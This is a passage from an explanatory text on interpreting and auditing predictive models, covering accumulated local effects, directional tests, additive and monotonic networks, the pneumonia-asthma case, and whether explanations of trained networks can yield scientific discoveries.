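For real patients, the last term is never more than 0.005, so it would barely affect the network's measured accuracy. But partial dependence combines every value of a with every value of b. If the ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the partial dependence curve for a falls at first. An auditor would conclude that more breathlessness lowers the score of mild cases, even though a slightly higher breathlessness rating raises every real patient's score.

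A marginal plot avoids impossible patients by averaging the output only over people whose first rating is close to x. But these people also have similar second ratings, so the plot mixes the second rating's effect with the first's.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes accumulated local effects (ALE), which avoid both problems. The method divides the input's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it moves the input from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, keeps the other inputs the same and records the change in output. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages:

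ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

The first sum runs over the intervals up to x, and the second over the nₖ cases in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant only shifts the curve up or down. Each case's second rating is the same in both terms of the difference, so the effect of b cancels out.

| First rating | Partial dependence | Marginal plot | ALE, starting from 0 |
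|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Only ALE gives the correct slope of 1. Apley observed the same advantage in trained neural networks. He generated 200 cases with two strongly correlated inputs, trained a small network on them and repeated this 50 times with new data. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time. The partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful in many repetitions.

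ALE also needs fewer runs of the network than partial dependence, which takes 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points. But ALE is still an average, so it can hide opposite trends in different patients. Apley warns against interpreting either curve alone when the effect of one input depends strongly on another.

Recent work mostly accepts this criticism of partial dependence. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and individual curves for independent inputs, and ALE for correlated ones. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) extend ALE to score an input's overall importance. They note that common importance scores, including some based on Shapley values, become unreliable when inputs are highly correlated.

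### Counting violations

A directional test changes one input of a real case, runs the network again and checks whether the output moved in the expected direction. The violation rate is the share of tested cases in which it moved the wrong way. The hospital formula from the first section gives these results:

| Change | Expected effect on risk | Change in score | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
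| Make the patient 10 years older | rises | +0.5, or +1.3 if a patient with low oxygen passes 75 | 0% |
| Change normal oxygen to low | rises | +1.2 before age 75, +2.0 from then on | 0% |
| Remove asthma | falls | +0.7 | 100% |

The formula fails the last test for every patient with asthma, including the 80-year-old, whose risk rises from 33% to 50%. The failure shows that the model conflicts with medical expectations, but not which of the two is wrong.

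For a large network, the auditor can test only a sample. If a share p of patients violate the trend, the probability that n randomly chosen patients show no violation is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the violation rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding no violations among 1,000 patients would be about 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%, but only for that population and the size of change tested. For example, a test that raises each patient's age by ten years can miss a dip in the output that lasts three years.

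The changed case also has to be realistic. Suppose the network's inputs include asthma and the patient's total number of diseases. Removing asthma without lowering the total implies that the patient has another disease. The auditor should usually change both inputs, although the test then no longer isolates the effect of the asthma input.

Small changes are less likely to create impossible patients. Each difference in the ALE formula tests whether the output moves in the expected direction after a small change, so software that calculates an ALE curve can also count the negative differences before averaging them. In the breathlessness example, this would correctly find no violations.

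### Additive networks

Designers can make trends easier to check by giving each input its own curve. An additive model has the form:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) notes that the curves can be polynomials, splines (curves made of smoothly joined pieces) or neural networks. Neural additive models use a separate small network for each curve. A final step that turns the sum into a probability, as in the hospital model, does not change the direction of any trend.

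In an additive model, an input has the same effect in every case. The curves for individual cases are parallel, so a trend that holds on average also holds for every case, and the auditor can check it by looking at one graph. The plotted curves also describe exactly how the model computes its prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes.

The disadvantage is that the effect of one input cannot depend on another, so this form cannot include the hospital model's extra 0.8 for low oxygen in old age. Designers therefore often add terms for pairs of inputs, which they can plot as heat maps. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), terms with one or two inputs are often enough for tabular data, but researchers have hardly examined whether this is true of images and text. With pair terms, the auditor has to check the trend separately for different values of the second input.

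Even a single curve may be hard to describe. *BAM* (2026) criticises neural additive models and several of their successors for allowing curves of any shape, and proposes short formulas with few parameters instead. These formulas make the curves easier to interpret but limit what they can represent.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

An additive model's curves correctly describe that model, but another model trained on the same data can have different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training additive models on ten datasets. Some methods built the curves from decision trees and others from splines, but none used neural networks.

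The average AUC of the four best-known methods ranged only from 86.4% to 86.6%. Boosted trees that could combine inputs also reached 86.6%, so additive models lost little accuracy on average. The loss was larger on one dataset of intensive care patients, where a random forest (an average of many decision trees) reached 86.0% and the best additive model reached 83.5%.

On the COMPAS data about reoffending, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a similarly accurate tree model that favoured a few strong inputs showed almost none. Chang and colleagues warn that the tree model may have captured the effect of race through correlated inputs. An auditor who looked only at its curve for race could wrongly conclude that the model was unaffected by racial bias in the data.

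This is the Rashomon effect again, and the two breathlessness ratings show how it arises. Because a and b are almost equal, the following formulas give almost the same score for every real patient:

- a + b
- 2a
- 3a − b

The second rating, b, raises the score in the first formula, has no effect in the second and lowers the score in the third. A trend check on b would reject only the third formula, even though it is about as accurate as the other two. When several formulas fit the data about equally well, requiring the expected trend reduces accuracy very little.

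The training method can also determine whether a curve shows local reversals. In the intensive care data, tree-based models showed dips in the risk of death at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, but the spline model smoothed them away. Chang and colleagues think the risk dips because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

But a dip in a tree model's curve is weak evidence on its own. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree models still produced a jump near 225 and a drop near 175. They still recommend tree-based models overall, because these performed best across tests of accuracy, anomaly detection and recovery of known curves.

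### Monotonic networks

Designers who already know the direction of a trend can guarantee it. Suppose that all of a network's weights are zero or positive, and that each unit applies a rising function σ, meaning that a larger sum never gives a smaller result. A unit in the first layer computes:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + c)

If x₁ rises while the other inputs stay the same, the sum cannot fall, because w₁ is not negative. Then h cannot fall either, because σ is an increasing function. The same is true of every other unit in the first layer, so none of the inputs to the second layer falls. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output cannot fall.

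If an input should lower the output, designers reverse its sign. Inputs without an expected direction can first pass through an ordinary network with unrestricted weights. That network's outputs then enter the restricted network along with the other inputs. Those outputs don't change when x₁ changes, so the proof still applies.

These conditions are sufficient but can severely limit what the network can learn. The most common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to the result. The network can therefore represent a risk that rises ever faster with age, but not one that levels off. S-shaped functions avoid this restriction, but they make training harder and limit the output to a fixed range.

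Sartor and colleagues solve the problem by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, which replaces positive sums with zero. The mirrored function lets a network compute 1 + min(x − 1, 0), for example, which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays level. They prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers that alternate between the two functions can match any non-decreasing function at any finite number of points.

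They also propose a layer that does not restrict the weights:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + c

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns a fall into a rise. The layer is therefore monotonic whatever its weights are, so ordinary training methods can adjust the weights freely.

Sartor and colleagues compared this design with other methods that guarantee monotonicity:

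| Dataset and measure | S-shaped functions, non-negative weights | Best of all other methods | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Heart disease, accuracy | 89% | 90% | 94% |
| Car fuel economy, mean squared error | 10.31 | 7.44 | 7.34 |
| Blog feedback, typical error | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.149 |

The new design's clearest improvement over the best competitor is on heart disease. The other differences are small, and its lead on fuel economy is well within the variation between runs. The comparison does not include an ordinary network without the guarantee, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. The guarantee covered only some inputs, such as 2 of 13 for heart disease and 8 of 280 for blog feedback.

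A cheaper alternative is to penalise wrong slopes during training. For an input that should raise the output, the penalty can be:

λ × Σ max(0, −slope at training case i)

This lets designers keep an ordinary network, but it checks the slope only at the training cases. Sartor and colleagues point out that the network can still violate the trend elsewhere, particularly for inputs unlike the training data. Other software can prove that a trained network never violates the trend, but the proof can require too much computation to be practical.

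### The pneumonia case

The asthma example comes from a large American research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the one in the hospital formula.

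A less accurate system that learned readable rules exposed the problem. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because these patients received faster and closer attention, which usually meant going straight to intensive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

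The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma input or training without asthma patients, but they could not find out what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive care, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for the planned trial. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

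A directional test could have checked the neural networks for the asthma pattern without anyone understanding their weights. It could also have checked for a pregnancy pattern, if the data recorded pregnancy and someone had thought to test for it. But it could not have checked for the patterns that worried the researchers most, which were the ones nobody suspected.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project. The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died, with 46 inputs per patient. The model summed one curve per input and ten terms for pairs of inputs, built from decision trees rather than neural networks. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest.

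The curves showed that asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning it was normal or nobody had measured it.

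The curve for age rose steeply from about 66 and levelled off after 85. A monotonic network with only ReLU and non-negative weights could not have represented this shape. The pair term for age and cancer showed that cancer added most to the risk of the youngest patients. To check the age trend for cancer patients, an auditor therefore has to add this term to the general age curve.

An expert can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common among people with asthma, and these inputs could still lower asthma patients' predicted risk. Forcing the model to be monotonic in asthma alone would leave the same problem. The expert can also learn little from the data about how high to redraw the asthma curve, because most of the asthma patients had received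 intensive care.

### Predicting deaths and choosing treatment

The asthma pattern was a correct prediction of who would die under the care that patients received at the time. It was misleading only as a guide to changing that care. The following invented figures show how both can be true:

| Patients | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 900 patients, 5% die | 100 patients, 25% die | 70 deaths (7.0%) |
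| 1,000 without asthma | 100 patients, 4% die | 900 patients, 12% die | 112 deaths (11.2%) |

A model that does not know which care patients will receive should predict a lower risk for those with asthma, because their overall death rate is 7.0%, compared with 11.2% for the others. Yet under either kind of care, patients with asthma die more often than the others. If the hospital relied on the model and gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, and the 25% death rate under that care applied to all of them, 250 would die instead of 70.

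The expected direction in a trend check therefore depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. If it is forecasting next month's deaths and its care will stay the same, asthma should lower the predicted risk, and forcing the model to raise it would make the forecast worse. To decide who can safely do without intensive care, the hospital has to estimate each patient's risk of death without that care, and asthma should raise that estimate.

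Adding the type of care as an input would correct the direction of asthma's effect in this example, because asthma raises the death rate in both care columns. Doctors choose the care after seeing the prediction, so they would have to run the model for each option. The difference between the two outputs would measure the benefit of intensive care only if the patients who received it were otherwise similar to those who did not. Doctors often reserve intensive care for the sickest patients, so a model trained on real records could instead learn that intensive care raises the risk of death.

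## Learning new relations from a network

A scientist who studies a trained network hopes to learn a relation that is true of the world, previously unknown and possible for people to state. Accurate predictions alone don't provide one. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could, although its developers could not isolate the knee defects behind its predictions.

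They also explain why people must be able to state the relation. If people learn from a network only that one set of defendants is more likely to go to jail than another, they can't infer anything about defendants in a different court. Once they can state that skin colour affects who goes to jail, they can ask whether it also affects police decisions, and whether that effect weakens at night, when skin colour is harder to see.

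### Four tests of a discovery

A claim to have learned something new from a network can face four tests:

1. The explanation matches the network. This is faithfulness.
2. The relation holds in new data, meaning cases that nobody used to train the network or to find the relation.
3. Known variables do not already account for the relation.
4. The relation survives an experiment or, in mathematics, a proof. In an experiment, someone changes the supposed cause and observes what happens.

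The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would pass the first two tests. The asthma term is visible in the hospital formula, and the pattern would probably reappear in any hospital that treats these patients as urgently. It fails the third test because differences in care explain it. The fourth test would require doctors to withhold intensive care from randomly chosen patients with asthma, which no hospital could justify.

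A relation can also pass the fourth test without passing the first. If a chemist misreads a network's explanation and makes a drug that cures infections, the drug is still a discovery, but we shouldn't credit the explanation for it.

### Oh and Jin's argument

Many researchers train an accurate model, explain it with a method such as SHAP and present the result as an insight into nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model and the explanation are both perfect. They represent it as a chain:

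f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, h is the model that approximates it, and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Their argument has six steps:

1. A test of the model's reliability compares its predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes.
2. A test of the explanation's faithfulness compares it with the model.
3. A claim about how the phenomenon works concerns its structure, meaning its causes, its mechanism or what would happen if something were different.
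4. Two models can make the same predictions through different internal structures.
5. Both models then pass the reliability test, and a faithful explanation of either one passes the faithfulness test, even if only one model has the phenomenon's structure.
6. No combination of the two tests, however strict, can therefore show which model that is.

The missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory, similar systems whose structure scientists already know, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

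Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases. The first is a 2021 study in which networks learned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps correctly showed what the networks relied on. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers partly identified the source. In new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

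New data exposed that fault, but the second case is harder to detect. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A network that responds to posture will then make the same predictions as one that responds to disease, and researchers can't tell the two apart by collecting more data of the same kind. They could do so with a single sick patient who lies the way healthy patients do. They would have to create that case by altering an image, or find a ward where every patient lies in the same position. To do either, they need to know something about the disease or the hospital that they can't learn from the model's accuracy or its explanation.

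In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input, but its structure could still be different. For example, one program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time and another calculates n(n + 1)/2, and they always give the same answer. If a clerk also always gives that answer, a faithful description of either program does not show how the clerk got it. A scientist whose model happened to work the same way as the phenomenon would believe something true about it, but only by luck.

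The third case is convincing for hidden mechanisms but less so for the effects of the inputs. Suppose f gives the outcome a patient would have if doctors changed the treatment. A model that agrees with f for every patient and treatment correctly predicts that outcome, however it calculates it. Ordinary training data, like the pneumonia records, don't provide such an f, because they show only what happened to patients under the treatment they received.

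Oh and Jin discuss post-hoc explanations, but their argument applies no matter when an explanation is produced. The hospital formula is its own explanation, so it is completely faithful, but it does not show that asthma protects anyone.

Designers could instead build known causes into the network, so that a faithful explanation would describe the real structure. Oh and Jin accept this but point out that the designers supplied that structure. Even if designers specify the network's parts and connections, the network can still carry out each step in its own way, and its explanation will not show how nature does it. The same limit applies to biology-informed networks, where a connection copied from a catalogue of genes cannot count as a discovery.

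### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could have come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it did. "Asthma protects the lungs against pneumonia" would be a how-possibly explanation of the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma, because it could produce that pattern. "Doctors treat these patients sooner" is the how-actually explanation if that is the real cause.

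Oh and Jin conclude that an accurate model with a faithful explanation can't establish a how-actually explanation by itself. They think it can contribute to how-possibly explanations, but only with some support from outside the model, because the model's description does not separate features that matter in nature from accidents of the training data. A description can meet this modest requirement by fitting earlier theory, agreeing with evidence from better-known systems, or simply being testable.

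The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a network without understanding how the network works. The limit on what they can learn is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. She compares such networks to highly idealised scientific models, which can provide how-possibly explanations even though they are literally false.

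Beisbart replies in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that evidence for the link may be of the wrong kind. Researchers can have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations without knowing whether it contains an explanation. Deep Patient's inputs probably include causes or signs of disease, but a doctor doesn't learn from a correct prediction why a particular patient is ill.

Beisbart sets five conditions for understanding why something happened:

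- There is an explanation, such as one that contains a law, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can reason with it, for example about what would have happened under other conditions.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.

Beisbart applies them to a group of 32 networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used hardly any meteorology. Scientists know that a conventional weather simulation contains the laws of fluid motion, because programmers put them there. They don't know whether the networks contain those laws, so they can't accept the laws on the basis of the networks or reason with them. Someone who has run the networks many times may be able to guess their predictions, but Beisbart does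 not count this as understanding why the weather behaves as it does.

Beisbart is more positive about comparing several runs. In one study, researchers trained a random forest on the history of the Earth's temperature and ran it with and without human influence on the climate. Only the run with human influence reproduced the observed warming, which suggests that people are a partial cause. Beisbart thinks a neural network could give similar results. The method works only if changing the input does not also change some other cause. Changing whether a patient has asthma would not meet this condition, because patients with asthma also receive different care.

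Beisbart seems to disagree with Oh and Jin about networks that succeed in an extremely broad range of cases. He finds it plausible that such a network would have to trace real laws or causes, although he thinks current networks are too narrow to support that inference. Oh and Jin's third case shows that even universal success does not guarantee a shared structure. Both views can be right, because broad success could make a shared structure more likely without proving it.

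### Five claimed discoveries

The following table shows how five claims fared on the four tests.

| Claim | Explanation matches the network | Holds in new data | Goes beyond what people knew | Experiment or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges jail well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often | Partly | Passed | Passed for the variables tried | Tried on volunteers, not judges |
| Compounds with a certain structure kill resistant bacteria | Partly | Passed | Passed for the structure | Passed in mice, not tried in people |
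| A formula gives the density of matter around clumps of dark matter | Partly | Passed in simulations | Better than a formula designed by hand | Not tried |
| Some of AlphaZero's chess concepts can improve grandmasters' play | Partly | Passed on new positions | Passed by comparison with human games | Tried on four people without a control group |
| The lengths of DNA fragments in blood indicate Alzheimer's disease | Reported by the companies | Reported by the companies | Not settled | Not tried |

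### Faces and jailing decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to find out what influences US judges when they decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail. The law requires judges to base this decision on risks, such as the risk that the defendant will commit another crime. The researchers collected records of 81,166 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and kept about 51,000 cases with usable police photographs. Judges had jailed about 23% of the defendants.

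They trained one network to predict the judges' decisions from the photographs alone. Its AUC was only 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But judges' decisions are hard to predict from any data, and the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation the researchers could predict. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of predicted risk of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

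These figures concern what judges do. They don't show that a face reveals whether someone will commit a crime.

The researchers then checked whether the network's predictions reflected only known influences. They considered age, gender, race and skin colour, along with four impressions from earlier psychological research: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Together, these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and controlling for them hardly reduced the network's ability to predict the judges' decisions. The researchers also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed. The network remained highly predictive after they controlled for these guesses, so its predictions drew on something that people did not already use, even unconsciously.

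To identify it, they used a second network that generates realistic faces. They gradually altered each face in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. This produced pairs of faces that differed in little except what changed the prediction, whereas two real photographs would have differed in many irrelevant ways.

The researchers feared that people might see whatever occurred to them in the altered faces, as they do in inkblots. An idea reached that way could still be correct, but nobody could credit the procedure for it. The researchers therefore showed the pairs to paid participants instead of interpreting them themselves. The participants tried to pick the face with the higher predicted risk and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy was only slightly better than chance at first but soon rose to nearly 70%. They then described the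 difference in their own words. According to Bocconi University, over 30% named the same feature, which the researchers call "well-groomed".

The researchers then repeated the procedure with pairs that were equally well-groomed. This time, participants noticed that one face was wider or puffier, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Separate groups of people then rated real photographs for each feature, and both ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The two features explained far more of the predictions than race or skin colour did, but not all of them. A correlation also doesn't show whether the network responds to grooming itself or to something that accompanies it, so the first test is only partly passed.

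The evidence from new data is stronger. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases, including the last six months of arrests, and analysed them only after the journal had accepted the paper. The main findings were similar. Holding back data in this way protects against the common problem of trying many analyses and reporting a pattern that arose by chance.

In the data the researchers used to develop the procedure, judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. They jailed the quarter with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than the quarter with the least heavy faces. Both relations remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and the four known impressions, and neither seemed to be just a proxy for drug use, mental illness or poverty. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known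 of either relation.

Judges also receive information that was missing from the data. If some defendants look dishevelled because they fought with the police, and judges hear about the fights in court, the judges might jail dishevelled defendants more often without reacting to their appearance.

An experiment can rule out this kind of explanation by assigning appearance at random. Ludwig and Mullainathan gave volunteers invented cases with criminal records and randomly altered photographs. The volunteers were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This shows that appearance can influence such a decision, but not that it influences judges, which Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open. They therefore have a well-supported how-possibly explanation of the judges' behaviour.

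Their procedure can find only features that people can name. They acknowledge that it could not produce a completely new concept, such as gravity or probability.

### A class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong and colleagues looked for chemical structures that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. They first tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the bacteria from growing and which harmed human cells. They then trained networks on the results and used the networks to predict both effects for 12,076,365 other compounds.

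For promising compounds, a search algorithm looked for the part of the molecule that accounted for the prediction. It removed atoms and bonds and ran the network on what was left, to find a small fragment that the network still predicted to be active. Compounds that share such a fragment may form a structural class. A chemist can understand this explanation immediately and buy or make other members of the class.

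The search helps make the explanation faithful because it runs the network on each fragment. But a fragment on its own may be unlike any molecule in the training data, so the network's rating of it could be unreliable. SHAP has the same problem with impossible patients.

Wong and colleagues tested 283 of the compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the classes that the fragments had suggested, so the explanations helped predict new results. The researchers had excluded compounds that closely resembled known antibiotics. One class worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and against another group of resistant bacteria. It also reduced MRSA infections in the skin and thighs of mice.

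The explanation identified a structure but not how it kills bacteria, which the researchers investigated separately. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes strong evidence that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient that bacteria need to produce energy. Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that the same laboratory discovered in 2020, appears to work in a similar way, so the class of compounds was new but the general mechanism was not.

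This case passed the fourth test more convincingly than the others because the compounds killed bacteria in living animals. They may still be unsafe or ineffective as medicines for people. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, report that around 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials because they are toxic or don't work well enough.

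### Formulas from a network's parts

Physicists usually want a formula, and symbolic regression searches for one by combining variables and constants with operations such as addition, multiplication and powers. It favours formulas that fit the data well without being too long. The number of possible formulas grows so quickly with their length that a direct search often fails when there are many variables.

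Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search easier by dividing the problem with a network. They used a graph network, which treats objects as points and their interactions as links. For a group of moving bodies, it calculates:

message from j to i = E(body i, body j)

acceleration of i = V(body i, sum of the messages to i)

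E and V are small neural networks. A penalty during training kept most of the numbers in each message close to zero, leaving a few that could represent forces. The researchers then used symbolic regression to find one formula for E and another for V. Each search involved far fewer variables than a search for the complete relation would have.

They first tried this on simulated bodies whose force laws they had chosen, and recovered many of those laws. They then tried it on a problem without a known answer, using simulations of the universe in which dark matter gathers in clumps. They trained a network to predict how dense the matter around each clump is from the properties of its neighbours. The formula they extracted from the network was more accurate than one that experts had designed by hand.

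To see whether the formula held outside the training data, they repeated the work without the clumps in the densest surroundings.

| Average error | Clumps like those in training | Clumps in denser surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula does not match the network it came from perfectly, since it is less accurate on familiar clumps, but it is much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. An imperfectly faithful explanation can therefore be closer to the truth than the model it explains, perhaps because a short formula can't reproduce all the accidents of the training data.

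All of these clumps came from simulations, so the formula passed the second test only for the simulated universe. Cranmer and colleagues did not derive the formula from physical laws or test it against observations of the real universe.

A later study from 2023 applied a similar method to the real orbits of planets and moons and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers used existing knowledge to build the network. They designed its links to represent forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws. The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, without being given the masses. Because the law was already known, the study showed that the method can work but was not a discovery.

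### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in its network that the best human players lacked.

They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it had considered. If z stands for the network's activity in each line, the concept has to satisfy:

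v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Among the directions that met this condition, the researchers looked for one with few non-zero numbers. Many directions found this way could be meaningless, so they filtered them for concepts that were teachable and new. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether it chose better moves in new positions. To check whether a concept was new, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could represent the concept.

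Four leading grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried different puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the second set of puzzles than in the first.

The result suggests that the players learned something, but the study had no control group of players who practised without seeing the solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles or players realising that the right answers would be unusual. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, whereas a more direct experiment would test whether players who had learned a concept won more often from such positions.

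It is also unclear whether the grandmasters could state what they had learned. They studied examples without a definition of the concept, and the researchers described the ideas afterwards. So even if the players improved, the study only partly meets the requirement that people be able to state the relation.

### An Alzheimer's marker

In January 2026, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Prima Mente, which develops AI for brain diseases, announced a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a network called Pleiades on fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The network could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. When the companies examined what it relied on, they found that fragment lengths were especially important.

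A biologist can state and measure this relation without the network. The companies report that a simpler model based on fragment lengths also worked for a separate group of patients. The companies and their collaborators ran the checks published with the announcement, so independent researchers still have to repeat them.

Fragment lengths can change for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's. For example, if a blood sample waits too long in the laboratory, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. If a clinic processed patients' samples later than healthy volunteers' samples, the groups could differ even if the disease had no effect. Independent researchers could test for this by collecting and processing all the samples in the same way, without telling the laboratory staff which came from patients.

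## When the three demands conflict

A single network can't always give the doctor, the auditor and the scientist what they want. Enforcing known trends or restricting explanations to established concepts rules out some of the surprises a scientist is looking for. A complete description of a large network's computation may be useless to a doctor.

### Enforced trends

Suppose that medical opinion about some input is wrong, and a hospital builds that opinion into its network as a monotonic constraint. The case that this network can't expose the mistake is short:

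1. A network can show that a trend is false only if its output moves the other way after training.
2. The constraint prevents this, whatever the training data contain.
3. The network's agreement with the trend is therefore no evidence that the trend is true.

The best reply is that designers can look for the evidence in the network's accuracy instead, by training it with and without the constraint. A constraint that conflicts with the data should make the predictions worse. In the invented figures for 2,000 pneumonia patients, 7.0% of those with asthma died, compared with 11.2% of the others. A model that uses only asthma has an AUC of 0.56. If the constraint prevents asthma from lowering the predicted risk, the model can do no better than ignore asthma, and the AUC falls to 0.50.

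Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, made this comparison on five public credit datasets, using boosted decision trees rather than neural networks. On the two largest datasets, the constraints lowered the AUC by at most 0.2%. The largest loss, between 2.0% and 2.9%, was on data about Polish companies, where he constrained 41 of the 64 inputs. He imposed a direction only where economic reasoning was clear and checked it against the training data, so these losses come mostly from enforcing trends that the data already supported.

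A low cost is weak evidence for a trend, as Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, shows with a short proof. A model that ignores an input satisfies every monotonic constraint on that input, rising or falling. The best constrained model therefore can't be worse than the best model without the input:

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of removing the input

If other inputs carry the same information, removing the input barely reduces performance, so even a constraint that contradicts the data will look as if it does almost no harm to performance. Suppose the pneumonia data also record who has an inhaler, and everyone with asthma has one and nobody else does. The constrained model can predict a lower risk for people with inhalers, and its AUC returns to 0.56.

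Kriuk observed this effect when predicting wildfire severity from 26,681 records. He forced the predictions to follow textbook trends for four weather inputs and measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1. The constraints lowered the score by 0.35 when the model did not have each fire's coordinates. They lowered it by only 0.05 when the model also had the coordinates, even though its unconstrained predictions went against the textbook trends about half the time.

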